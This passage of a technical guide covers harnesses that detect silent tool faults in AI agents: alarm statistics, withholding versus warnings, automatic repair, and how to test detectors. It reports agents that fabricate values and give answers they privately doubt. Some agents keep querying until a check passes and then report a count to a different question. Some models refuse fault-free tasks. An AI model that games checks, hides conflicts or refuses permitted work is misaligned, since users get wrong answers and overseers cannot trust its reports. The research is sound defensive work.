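Platanios and colleagues found that dependence was a serious problem in practice. They used classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Each classifier used a different kind of evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs around it, to judge whether the phrase belonged to a category (for example, whether "Monongahela" is a river). The researchers had the right answers for about 20,000 phrases in each of 15 categories, and used these answers only to check the estimates.

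With three classifiers, the exact calculation was off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some estimates fell outside the possible range. Although NELL's developers had worked hard to make the errors independent, pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This is close to the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs.

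The researchers' main method chooses the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least dependence between errors, so it does not require the errors to be independent. With four classifiers, its estimates were off by an average of 0.5 points, and it ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. On a harder problem, matching brain scans to the story passage someone was reading, its estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight.

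Few agents have eight ways to look up the same fact, and the method can still give wrong estimates. For the three stock tools with the shared feed, it would return the same wrong estimates as the exact calculation, because independent errors at those rates would produce exactly the observed agreement. A builder should therefore check the estimates against a sample of known answers, as in the earlier test for shared errors, before using them as weights.

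Invariants can supply evidence that agreement cannot. A later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical constraints, such as two categories that cannot both apply. If classifiers' answers break a constraint, at least one classifier is wrong. Constraints can also help when two databases conflict, because if only one database's counts fail the count identity, that database is more likely to be wrong.

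### Tracing a fault back through a task

In a longer task, the tool that produced the suspicious result may have received bad data from an earlier step. *FALAT* (2026), a system for tracing agent failures, starts from the observation that later steps can look reasonable while carrying an early mistake forward. It maps which steps depend on which, then discards any step that could not have affected the final output.

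A builder can apply the same idea to a log by working backwards from the conflict to the earliest step that had good inputs and a bad result. Changing one thing at a time then helps show whether the fault lay in the input, the context or the tool itself, the three sources that Sun and colleagues distinguish. If the people-search API returns nothing for `vice_president` but thousands of people for `vp`, the input was wrong. If both values return nothing for a company that certainly has vice presidents, the tool or its data is more likely at fault.

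Conflicts between tools may be easier to trace than other errors. In *AgentHallu* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 located errors involving conflicting results from parallel tool calls notably more accurately than other tool-use errors. The paper suggests that such conflicts produce more explicit contradictions.

### How many alarms are real

Before looking for the source of a fault, the harness needs to know how likely it is that there is one. That depends on the share of results that are faulty, known as the base rate, as well as on the check. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

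*share of alarms that are real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)*.

The learned rules from the previous section had a hit rate of 79.6% and a false-alarm rate of 1.39%. In 10,000 results, they would perform as follows:

| Faulty results | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 139 | 5% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 138 | 37% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 796 | 125 | 86% |

The check is equally good in every row, but when faults are rare, most of its alarms are false because correct results far outnumber faulty ones. The language-model judge that Dip and colleagues tested catches slightly more faults, but its alarms are much less reliable. It flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones, so if 1% of runs were faulty, only 6% of its alarms would be real.

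When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few faults. At a base rate of 1%, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of alarms that are real from 37% to 42%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 54%.

The benefit of acting on alarms also depends on the base rate of faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah added warnings to suspicious results and estimated that this would do no net harm at any base rate. But at the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals, the warnings would do more good than harm only if at least about 32% of tasks contained a fault.

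A builder can try to estimate the base rate from the share of results that raise an alarm, *q*:

*p = (q − f) / (h − f)*.

If the learned rules flag 2.17% of results, their detection and false-alarm rates imply that about 1% of results are faulty. This estimate is fragile when faults are rare. On recorded responses from public tools, the same rules flagged only 0.80%, which would imply a negative fault rate, so the false-alarm rate measured on the benchmark evidently did not apply to those tools.

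### Requiring two alarms or accepting either

A harness with two checks can act only when both raise an alarm, or when either does. If both checks have the learned rules' rates and operate independently, the results are:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, if 1% of results are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 79.6% | 1.39% | 37% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 63.4% | 0.02% | 97% |
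| Either may raise an alarm | 95.8% | 2.76% | 26% |

The result in the second row depends heavily on the two checks raising false alarms independently. If one in five of the first check's false alarms also sets off the second, perhaps because both flag unfamiliar currencies, the share of alarms that are real falls from 97% to 70%.

Repeating a failed check on a fresh response, as SilentGuard does, adds little overhead and means that two alarms are required. This does not help much with learned rules, because their false alarms tend to recur when the harness repeats the call.

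The two checks may also detect different faults, as the count identity and the learned rules do. If the harness required both alarms, it would miss any fault that only one check can detect. It makes sense to require both alarms when the checks look for the same faults, and to accept either when they look for different ones.

Accepting an alarm from either check leads to more false alarms, especially in long tasks. If an agent makes 20 calls and false alarms are independent, at least one false alarm will occur in 24% of fault-free tasks with one check and 43% with two.

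### Which cue can detect which fault

To combine checks sensibly, a builder needs to know what each can detect. In the table, a **shared bad source** is wrong data that two tools both use. A **consistent lie** is Dip and colleagues' term for an API that returns wrong counts and adjusts its other answers so that they still add up.

| Fault | Second tool | Another modality | Earlier results | Same call again | Related question |
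|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random glitch | Yes, as both rarely fail at once | Yes, if it shows the same fact | If the value jumps too far | Yes, once the glitch clears | Usually, as only some answers are wrong |
| Ignored filter | Yes, if it applies the filter | Rarely, as few counts have a matching image | Only if the fault is new | No, the fault recurs | Yes, the parts don't add up |
| Stale cache | Yes, if its data is fresher | Yes, if it shows the current state | If the value should have changed | No, the cache returns the same copy | If some of the answers are fresh |
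| Misread image | If it makes different mistakes | Yes, if it doesn't rely on the image | If the label changes between views | Rarely, as most detectors repeat their labels | If cropping the image changes the label |
| Slow drift | Once the gap exceeds the tolerance | Once the gap exceeds the tolerance | Only against a fixed earlier value | No, the drift between calls is tiny | Rarely, as the answers drift together |
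| Shared bad source | No, it repeats the error | Only if its data comes from elsewhere | Only if the fault is new | No, the data is still wrong | No, wrong data can be consistent |
| Consistent lie | Yes, if it has its own data | Yes, if it has its own data | Only if the fault is new | No, the API repeats its answer | No, the API adjusts the other answers |

"Yes" means the cue can detect the fault, though it may not always do so. For a tool that returns counts, asking a related question and querying a second database work well together. The related question catches ignored filters using the same API, and the second database can expose a stale cache or a wrong answer that the tool returns consistently. Neither detects a bad source that both databases share; detecting that requires evidence with a separate origin.

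### Which check to run first

Checks that need no extra calls should come first, such as comparing a request with the published parameters or a result with learned rules. After that, the choice depends on what each check costs and how much harm it could prevent. Another check is worth running if

*p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × k*,

where *L* is the harm from acting on a wrong result, *c* is the cost of the check, and *k* is the cost of a false alarm. Here *p* is the chance that the result is still wrong after the earlier checks, and *h* is the share of the remaining faults that the new check would catch. If several checks qualify, the harness should start with the one that prevents the most expected harm for its cost, then recalculate *p*.

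Suppose a reviewer who is always right can check any result for $1. The review is worth the money when *p* is greater than 1/*L*, with *L* in dollars. If 1% of results are faulty, the chance of a fault rises to 37% when the learned rules raise an alarm and falls to 0.2% when they don't.

| Harm from a wrong result | Review if the chance of a fault exceeds | After an alarm (37%) | After no alarm (0.2%) |
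|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | Don't review | Don't review |
| $200 | 0.5% | Review | Don't review |
| $2,000 | 0.05% | Review | Review |

The harm from a wrong answer can be hard to put in dollars, so Dip and colleagues compared it with the value of a correct answer. Their system withholds counts that fail an exact check, but it also loses some correct answers this way. In runs with the faults it was designed for, withholding was better than having no check if a wrong answer did at least 0.2 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. For lists with unfamiliar faults, the harm had to be at least 1.9 times the good.

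## What to do when a check raises an alarm

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. The catalogue returns 240, and the count identity fails. The harness can respond in several ways:

- **Warn**: pass on the 240 with a note that it failed a check.
- **List other tools**: name the tools that could do the same step.
- **Permit abstention**: tell the agent that it may answer "cannot be determined".
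- **Withhold**: delete the 240 from the response before the agent reads it.
- **Repair**: work out the count another way and substitute the new number.
- **Ask a person**: pause the task and show someone the evidence.

A harness can combine these, for example by withholding a value and listing other tools.

### Warnings that agents ignore

Dip and colleagues compared most of these responses on AgentOrchBench, where every fault recurs on every call. The first three columns show how seven open models answered when there was a fault, and the last column shows their accuracy when there was none.

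| Response | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and list of tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholding (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
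| Automatic repair | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

A warning alone barely helped, although the agents had evidently read it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Advice from a language-model judge did no better. The judge saw the results of the harness's extra queries and marked suspect counts, but agents still reported the marked count in 77.4% of the runs where the judge marked one. Some were right to do so, because one of the six faults corrupts the extra queries and usually leaves the agent's own count intact.

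Permission to abstain worked only together with a warning. Without a check, the agents had no reason to doubt any particular count. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so a builder can't assume the combination will work with a new one.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a similar result from 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, most of them explicit errors. Telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall. When a tool silently returned only part of the data, the instruction did not help (38% without it, 40% with it), because the agents had not noticed anything was missing.

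### Conflicts that agents notice but do not report

Agents can also notice an error on their own and still pass it on. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in runs where a false tool result ended up in the answer. When a code tool had returned wrong numbers, two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs. They wrote out the correct value in 73% and 64% of them, but still gave the user the wrong one.

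GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4–15% of such runs. That may be an undercount, because the researchers could read only summaries of those models' reasoning. All these figures come from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they do not show how often noticing a conflict prevents a wrong answer.

Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave many of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

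Yang and colleagues also tried a warning, labelling false search results as "Low" reliability and telling the models to consider the label. With the label, six models repeated the false result 70.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% without it. Telling them to disclose conflicts reduced the rate only to 72.0%. These small effects are consistent with Dip and colleagues' findings, although the tools and faults were quite different.

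### Withholding the value

SilentGuard takes the decision away from the model when a count fails an exact check:

1. It repeats the call and the check, and releases the new count if it passes.
2. If the count fails again, it deletes the number from the response. A note tells the agent not to guess, and to send a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent reports an unchecked count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

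Deleting the failed count is important. In another version, the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong (0.5% to 24.8% across models). For about half of the wrong answers, the agent had kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

SilentGuard also requires an accepted query to have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise, an agent could report the verified number of all tumour samples as the number that passed quality control.

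The benefit of blocking results still depends on good evidence. When the judge could not see the results of the extra queries, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether the harness treated the judge's verdicts as advice or used them to block results. When the judge could see those results, 71.2% of answers were still wrong if its verdicts were treated as advice, but only 6.1% were wrong if they were used to block results.

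### The cost of withholding

Withholding prevented wrong answers mainly by preventing answers. Correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the ignored-NOT fault, since unguarded agents answered wrongly in only 6.2% of runs with that fault.

The loss was larger with lists of records. On unfamiliar faults, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

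In ordinary use, many runs have no fault, so withholding answers does less harm. Dip and colleagues combined their measurements to estimate what would happen if a quarter of runs had a fault. Without a check, agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, as in the previous section.

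The extra queries also take time. Runs with a fault averaged 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 without it. The judge was slower, at 47.2 seconds.

### Results with GPT-5.6

Dip and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The first three columns show wrong answers under faults, and the last shows average accuracy on fault-free tasks.

| Response | Sol | Terra | Luna | Correct, no fault |
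|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Model runs the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Withholding | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Without a check, Sol gave the most wrong answers, but it responded well to warnings. Terra and Luna often ignored them, so a builder who tested only Sol would have overestimated how well warnings work.

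Models that ran the check themselves gave few wrong answers, but they also failed most fault-free tasks, apparently by refusing to answer. Warnings also reduced accuracy on fault-free tasks. This is odd, because the count identity raised no false alarms when the researchers tested the harness alone. They ran these models on a company's internal platform and cannot release the logs, so outsiders can't investigate the cause.

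### Repairs that were wrong but marked as verified

In automatic repair, the harness recounts the records through other queries and releases the new number if it passes its own check. This looks like the best choice in the first table, with 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong.

The repair worked less well on the six faults that Dip and colleagues wrote after finalizing the design. They ran 36 tasks with each fault, using only the harness.

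| Response | Correct | Wrong | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withholding | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong counts, 49 were repairs that the harness had marked as verified. Most of these repairs came from a fault in which part of the database timed out. Without a check, 16 of the 36 counts for that fault would have been correct, but after repair only 2 were. With another fault, which skipped some tied records, repair corrected every wrong count.

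Users cannot tell a false "verified" from a true one. On the faults the repair was built for, withholding the answer would be better than repairing it only if a wrong answer did at least 43.6 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. On the unfamiliar faults, the threshold fell to 0.8. A builder should therefore repair only faults that the harness can identify, and label the new value as a repair.

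Training a model to repair suspect counts had a similar weakness. Dip and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, with the check's warnings in its input. It gave wrong answers on 6.7% of tasks with unfamiliar faults when trained to refuse suspect counts, and on 45.3% when trained to repair them.

### Notices that list other tools

Warnings did much better in Panthi and Abdelfattah's study. Their monitor leaves a suspicious result in place and attaches a notice that the agent may ignore. The notice names the broken rule and lists tools that could redo the step. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text when the monitor's rule required a whole number, and the notice listed the same tool and another weather service.

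Four models each attempted 80 ToolMaze workflows with silent faults. Notices raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). They turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. After a notice, the agent next called a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases, another tool in 33.5%, and the flagged tool again in 14.0%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested which part of the notice mattered by attaching a general warning to every tool result, with or without the list. They ran 57 workflows with each of two DeepSeek models.

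| Notice | Completed runs, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Warning without the list | 30 |
| Warning with the list | 43 |

Essentially all of the gain came from the list. In a separate test, naming the exact rule that the result broke did no better than a general caution (40 completed runs against 43), but a test of that size could miss a difference of less than about 18 percentage points.

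A notice may not always need to list tools. On τ-bench, a simulated shop, the notice told agents to use the documented tools without naming any. When an order had an impossible status, the number of tasks one model completed still rose from 6 to 20 of 50. When an order's amounts did not add up, the number stayed at 35 of 50. Agents already completed most of those tasks despite the fault, so the notice had less room to help.

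Notices can also do harm. In 114 ToolMaze runs without a fault, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

### Why warnings worked in one study and failed in the other

In ToolMaze, an agent often has another way to complete a step, because several tools can do the same job and half of the silent faults clear after the first call. On AgentOrchBench, the catalogue's faults never clear, and no other service offers an easy way to get the count. A warned agent therefore has to report either a suspect number or none, and it usually reports the number.

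The first table supports this explanation. Adding a list of tools to the warning nearly halved wrong answers, from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%. The agents abstained more often instead of finding the right count. A few may have missed a way to get it, since automatic repair found many correct counts by writing different queries to the same catalogue.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, while Dip and colleagues separated wrong answers from abstentions. A notice can raise completion even if many of the remaining runs end in a wrong answer.

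Tests on public APIs show how important it is for an agent to have another option when the harness blocks its request. In Dip and colleagues' tests with misnamed filters, agents usually recovered after SilentGuard rejected the request and listed the allowed parameters.

Recovery depended on whether that list contained what the agent needed. On ChEMBL and iNaturalist, the right name was on the list, and every answer was correct. On NCBI's gene database and Europe PMC, where the filter belongs inside a text query, only 29% and 26% of answers were correct, respectively. When the documentation gave the wrong format for iNaturalist's dates, the harness could withhold the count but not supply the right format. Agents then abstained in 77.1% of runs and answered correctly in 2.9%.

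*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also suggests that withholding need not mean fewer correct answers. All of its tasks have another route to the answer. In one experiment, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned.

| Tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
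| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

In one experiment, replacing bad data with an explicit refusal made agents more likely to find the right answer. The experiment used no detector, so it shows how withholding data can help after a correct alarm but doesn't measure the harm from false alarms.

That drawback matters for learned rules, which often raise alarms on good results. On ToolMaze, Dip and colleagues compared withholding a result that failed a learned rule with warning the agent about it. Agents completed 32.1% of tasks with withholding and 33.5% with warnings, so withholding offered no advantage there.

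### Checking the final answer

A harness can also step in later, when the agent is about to submit its answer. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses a second, stronger model to give the agent advice once an explicit error has appeared. It then tests the final answer:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and the monitor objects if it finds none of them.
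2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows that the agent retrieved.
4. The second model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the user's.

The monitor's objection instructs the agent to revise its answer. The agent can resubmit once, so it can defend a correct answer against a false alarm. Across four agents and 2,100 runs with a fault, the monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. However, one of the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers with the monitor.

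The code-based tests replaced an earlier design in which the second model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of that design's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

The monitor is weakest on silent errors, and most of its benefit came from handling other faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, the monitor reduced fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs, because no explicit error had appeared. The code-based tests couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows. To catch missing rows, the monitor would need a check such as comparing the number of rows received with the reported row count.

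### Wording and placing the message

Once a check detects a silent error, the harness can send the agent an explicit error message. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested how the form of such a message affects what an agent does next. For each of three kinds of error, they wrote one sentence advising the agent to retry the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

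The position of the advice mattered as well as its content. When an error was impossible to fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original tool message. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's earlier request, it stopped only 2% of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. This last form worked best overall, but not for every model.

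On explicit ToolMaze errors, this form raised success by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's benchmark, which includes silent faults. But the system recognised errors from flags and text, so it could not detect a plausible wrong value. The study did not test alarms raised by comparisons.

As Woo and colleagues point out, a harness should advise a retry only for calls that are safe to repeat.

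### Asking a person

If the evidence cannot settle a conflict, a person may have to decide. The harness should contact that person rather than rely on the agent to do it, because agents in the AGENTABSTAIN tests often failed to mention conflicts.

Clear instructions can make an agent more likely to report explicit errors. Woo and colleagues tested a coding agent with two models on six tasks in which a service refused access. With the added instructions, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it did so in about 58% of runs and sometimes invented the data. The test was small and covered only explicit refusals.

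None of these experiments measured how well people handle alarms. A useful request for review would show at least the original question, the suspect value, the evidence against it and the action awaiting approval. A warning such as "This result may be unreliable" would leave the reviewer to repeat the investigation. For the catalogue, the harness could report that it found 240 tumour samples that passed, 240 that did not, and only 240 in total.

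### Choosing a response

An agent's response to an alarm should depend on how certain the check's result is, whether the agent has another way to proceed, and whether it can undo its next action. The rule below is an inference from these experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Check | Another route exists | No other route |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly certain**, such as a count identity tested on that API | Withhold the value and list the other tools or accepted parameters | Withhold the value and say that it cannot be determined |
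| **Less certain**, such as a rule learned from a few results | Keep the value, add a warning and list the other tools | Keep the value and tell the user that it is unconfirmed |

SilentGuard treats a check as nearly certain if its estimated chance of failing on a correct result is at most 1%. An exact rule qualifies automatically, but a builder should test the rule on the API before relying on it.

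After either kind of alarm, the harness should pause the next action if it cannot be undone, until an independent source confirms the value or a person approves the action. Suppose a learned rule flags an unfamiliar currency in a hotel's price. If the agent is only comparing hotels, it can keep the price, add a warning and check another booking site. If it is about to pay for a non-refundable room, the harness should stop the payment and ask the user.

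## Testing a detector before relying on it

A harness should delete the results a check flags only if the check is nearly always right, so a builder has to measure the check's accuracy before relying on it. The builder can do this with fault injection, corrupting chosen results to know which alarms are correct. Live traffic works poorly for this because nobody knows which of its results are silently wrong.

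### Setting up the test

A test for a detector has five steps:

1. Write tasks whose right answers come from the underlying records, not from the tool being tested. Hide these answers and the list of corrupted results from the agent and the detector.
2. Run every task in four ways: with and without a fault, and with and without the detector.
3. Inject several kinds of fault, each affecting only the first call in some runs and every call in others.
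4. Log every result before and after corruption, along with any alarm it raises.
5. Count hits and false alarms separately from the agent's right, wrong and missing answers.

An injected fault has to affect everything that a real one would. If the test corrupts only the count that the agent reads, the harness's follow-up queries go to an uncorrupted catalogue, and the count identity will catch faults it would miss in real use. Dip and colleagues avoided this by putting their faults inside the server. Similarly, a test of two stock tools should sometimes corrupt a feed that both of them read.

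The test also needs faults that the check will probably miss and correct results that may set it off:

| Check | Fault it may miss | Correct result that may raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Second tool | Both tools read the same wrong feed | Only one tool counts preprints |
| Screenshot | The browser captures the wrong tab | The page is still loading |
| Earlier results | The value drifts slowly | The value really did jump |
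| Same call again | The API ignores a filter every time | Someone adds a record between calls |
| Related question | The API matches word stems | Some records have no value for the field |

Learned rules also need to be tested on new results, because a rule will always fit the results it came from. Panthi and Abdelfattah divided their workflows into five groups and checked each group with rules learned from the other four. They also checked that their notices did not give away the solution by naming a single tool. In their main test, 91.5% of notices listed at least two tools.

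An injected fault does not always change anything. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 118 of 2,100 runs that should have had a fault never made the call that would trigger it. The fault that returns partial data occurred in 307 runs but left the result unchanged in 84 of them. If a detector caught 90% of the other 223, counting all 307 would lower its measured hit rate to 65%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded the first run of one test for a similar reason. An audit found that only 58% of the faults had hit the intended tool and that some of the counted detections were alarms about other tools. Kraishan checked for such problems in advance with a program that confirmed, for every task, that clean runs had no fault and that each injected fault occurred exactly once.

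The detector may not be working either. Wu tests each new check by deliberately causing the problem it should catch. When one check failed to raise an alarm, Wu discovered that 67 existing checks had been passing for months because they were running empty code.

### ToolMaze

A builder can start with an existing benchmark such as ToolMaze. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced it, and several of the studies in earlier sections used it. ToolMaze has 400 workflows of at least five tool calls each, and 270 simulated tools modelled on real APIs. A quarter of the workflows have only one route to the answer. Each workflow runs in five modes, making 2,000 tests.

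| Mode | Fault | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | – |
| P1 | Explicit error on the first call | 81.4% |
| P2 | Explicit error on every call | 38.1% |
| P3 | Silent error on the first call | 27.7% |
| P4 | Silent error on every call | 17.6% |

These are averages for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail. The last two figures are calculated from the paper's reported gaps between explicit and silent errors. An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary fault, switching tools after a persistent one, or stopping and reporting the problem if there is no other route.

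Recovery was 54 points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones when the fault was temporary, and 21 points lower when it was persistent. The second gap is smaller mainly because agents also recovered poorly from persistent explicit errors.

Every model receives the same corrupted response at the same point in a workflow. If several tools can do the step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

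Without the warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of fault-free workflows but only 6% of those with a persistent silent fault. Adding the warning raised completion of the faulty workflows to 25%. On AgentOrchBench, however, Dip and colleagues found that a checklist in the prompt reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 72.3%.

This is probably because the faults are different. ToolMaze's silent faults include physically impossible values, contradictory dates, missing fields and irrelevant responses. An agent can often find these by checking the result itself, but a count of 240 doesn't look wrong when the right count is 90. A detector that does well on ToolMaze may therefore miss plausible errors.

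ToolMaze measures completed tasks, recovery and wasted calls, but not false alarms, so a builder has to count false alarms in the fault-free runs. Dip and colleagues also found a bug in ToolMaze's agent loop. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, only the first ran, but the conversation kept them all, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. They fixed the bug and repeated the affected runs.

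### Faults that the designer did not plan for

A detector usually does best on the faults its designer had in mind. Dip and colleagues' count identity flagged 97.2% of tasks with the six faults it was built for, but only 56% of those with the six they wrote after finalizing the design. On the new faults, the harness left 24.5% of counts wrong, compared with 61.1% without a check. Each row below covers 36 tasks.

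| New fault | Tasks flagged | Wrong counts, no check | Wrong counts, SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches word stems | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Counts some tagged records twice | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| Part of the database times out | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Skips some tied records | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Uses an incomplete index | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Leaves out empty values after NOT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check flagged either nearly every task or none for most of these faults, so the overall result depends heavily on which faults the researchers included. If they had replaced the incomplete index with another fault like word-stem matching, SilentGuard would have left 39% of counts wrong instead of 24.5%. A builder should therefore report the results for each fault separately.

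Dip and colleagues wrote the new faults themselves, knowing how their check worked. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's more independent test, the fault writer never saw the detector's rules. The writer was given Wu's taxonomy of production incidents, two sample files and instructions for writing faults, and produced eight kinds of fault.

The detector caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's faults, but only 46.1% of the faults in runs with one DeepSeek model and 45.3% with another. There were only about 75 faults per model, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 57%, which is still clearly below 79.6%.

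In the first model's runs, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text. It caught 3 of 10 faults that replaced a result with an error page, as in the false news story in the first section, and none of the 8 that cut text off at a length limit.

The detector's notices did not change how many tasks the agents completed in this test. About two-thirds of runs succeeded even without them, but a completed task is weak evidence that a silent error did no harm. The researchers could trace the corrupted value in 122 runs. In 27 of those, it reached a later tool call or the final answer, and 17 of those 27 runs still counted as successful.

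### What production incidents add

Wu's taxonomy sorts 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live environment behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A chat app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program read a model's output by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field |
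| Software dropped the error or its cause | 5 | An alert about a used-up quota said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| A model turned bad data into a plausible story | 4 | An assistant saw an old alert in the chat and told the user to change a security setting |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

Many of these faults arose after a tool had returned its result, in a parser, a cache or the chat history. A test that corrupts only the tool's response would miss them, so a builder should also inject faults at those points.

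The longest incident shows why a detector must distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to look. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system blocked access to the disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the system's automated audit could have prevented them. As it stood before each incident, the audit would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it had no check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. A builder should therefore add each real incident to the tests, but not expect those tests to catch new kinds of fault.

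This evidence comes from a single system. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and the list omits failures that nobody noticed.

### How many clean results are enough

The count identity raised no false alarms on the 49 correct answers that Dip and colleagues replayed, which still allows a true rate of about 6%. That limit comes from the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent correct results. If the true rate is *f*, this chance is

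*(1 − f)ⁿ*.

A check with a false-alarm rate of 5.9% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 49 correct results, so a test with no false alarms rules out only rates above 5.9% with 95% confidence. If 1% of results are faulty and the check catches 97% of them, a false-alarm rate of 5.9% would mean that only 14% of alarms are real.

The limit may be even higher, because the 49 answers came from six APIs with five tasks each, so some answers must be to the same task. If they amount to only 30 independent tests, the limit rises to 9.5%.

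SilentGuard's estimate for a learned rule, 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean examples, is more lenient. It reaches the 1% cutoff for deleting a result when *n* is 98.

This formula gives the average rate to expect if every possible rate was equally likely before the test. The 95% limit is more cautious:

| Clean results with no false alarm | Estimate, 1/(*n* + 2) | Highest plausible rate (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|
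| 49 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 98 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A builder who needs to be confident that the rate is below 1% should therefore collect about 300 clean results, not 98. The cutoff also applies to each rule separately. If ten rules check the same result and each independently raises a false alarm on 1% of correct results, at least one will do so on 9.6% of them.

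### Scoring the runs

The test also needs a reliable way to score what the agent did. Researchers often use a language model as a judge and measure its consistency by having a second judge score the same runs. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two judges that each label 90% of runs "fine" at random will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

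where *pₒ* is the share of runs on which the judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The two random judges score 0.

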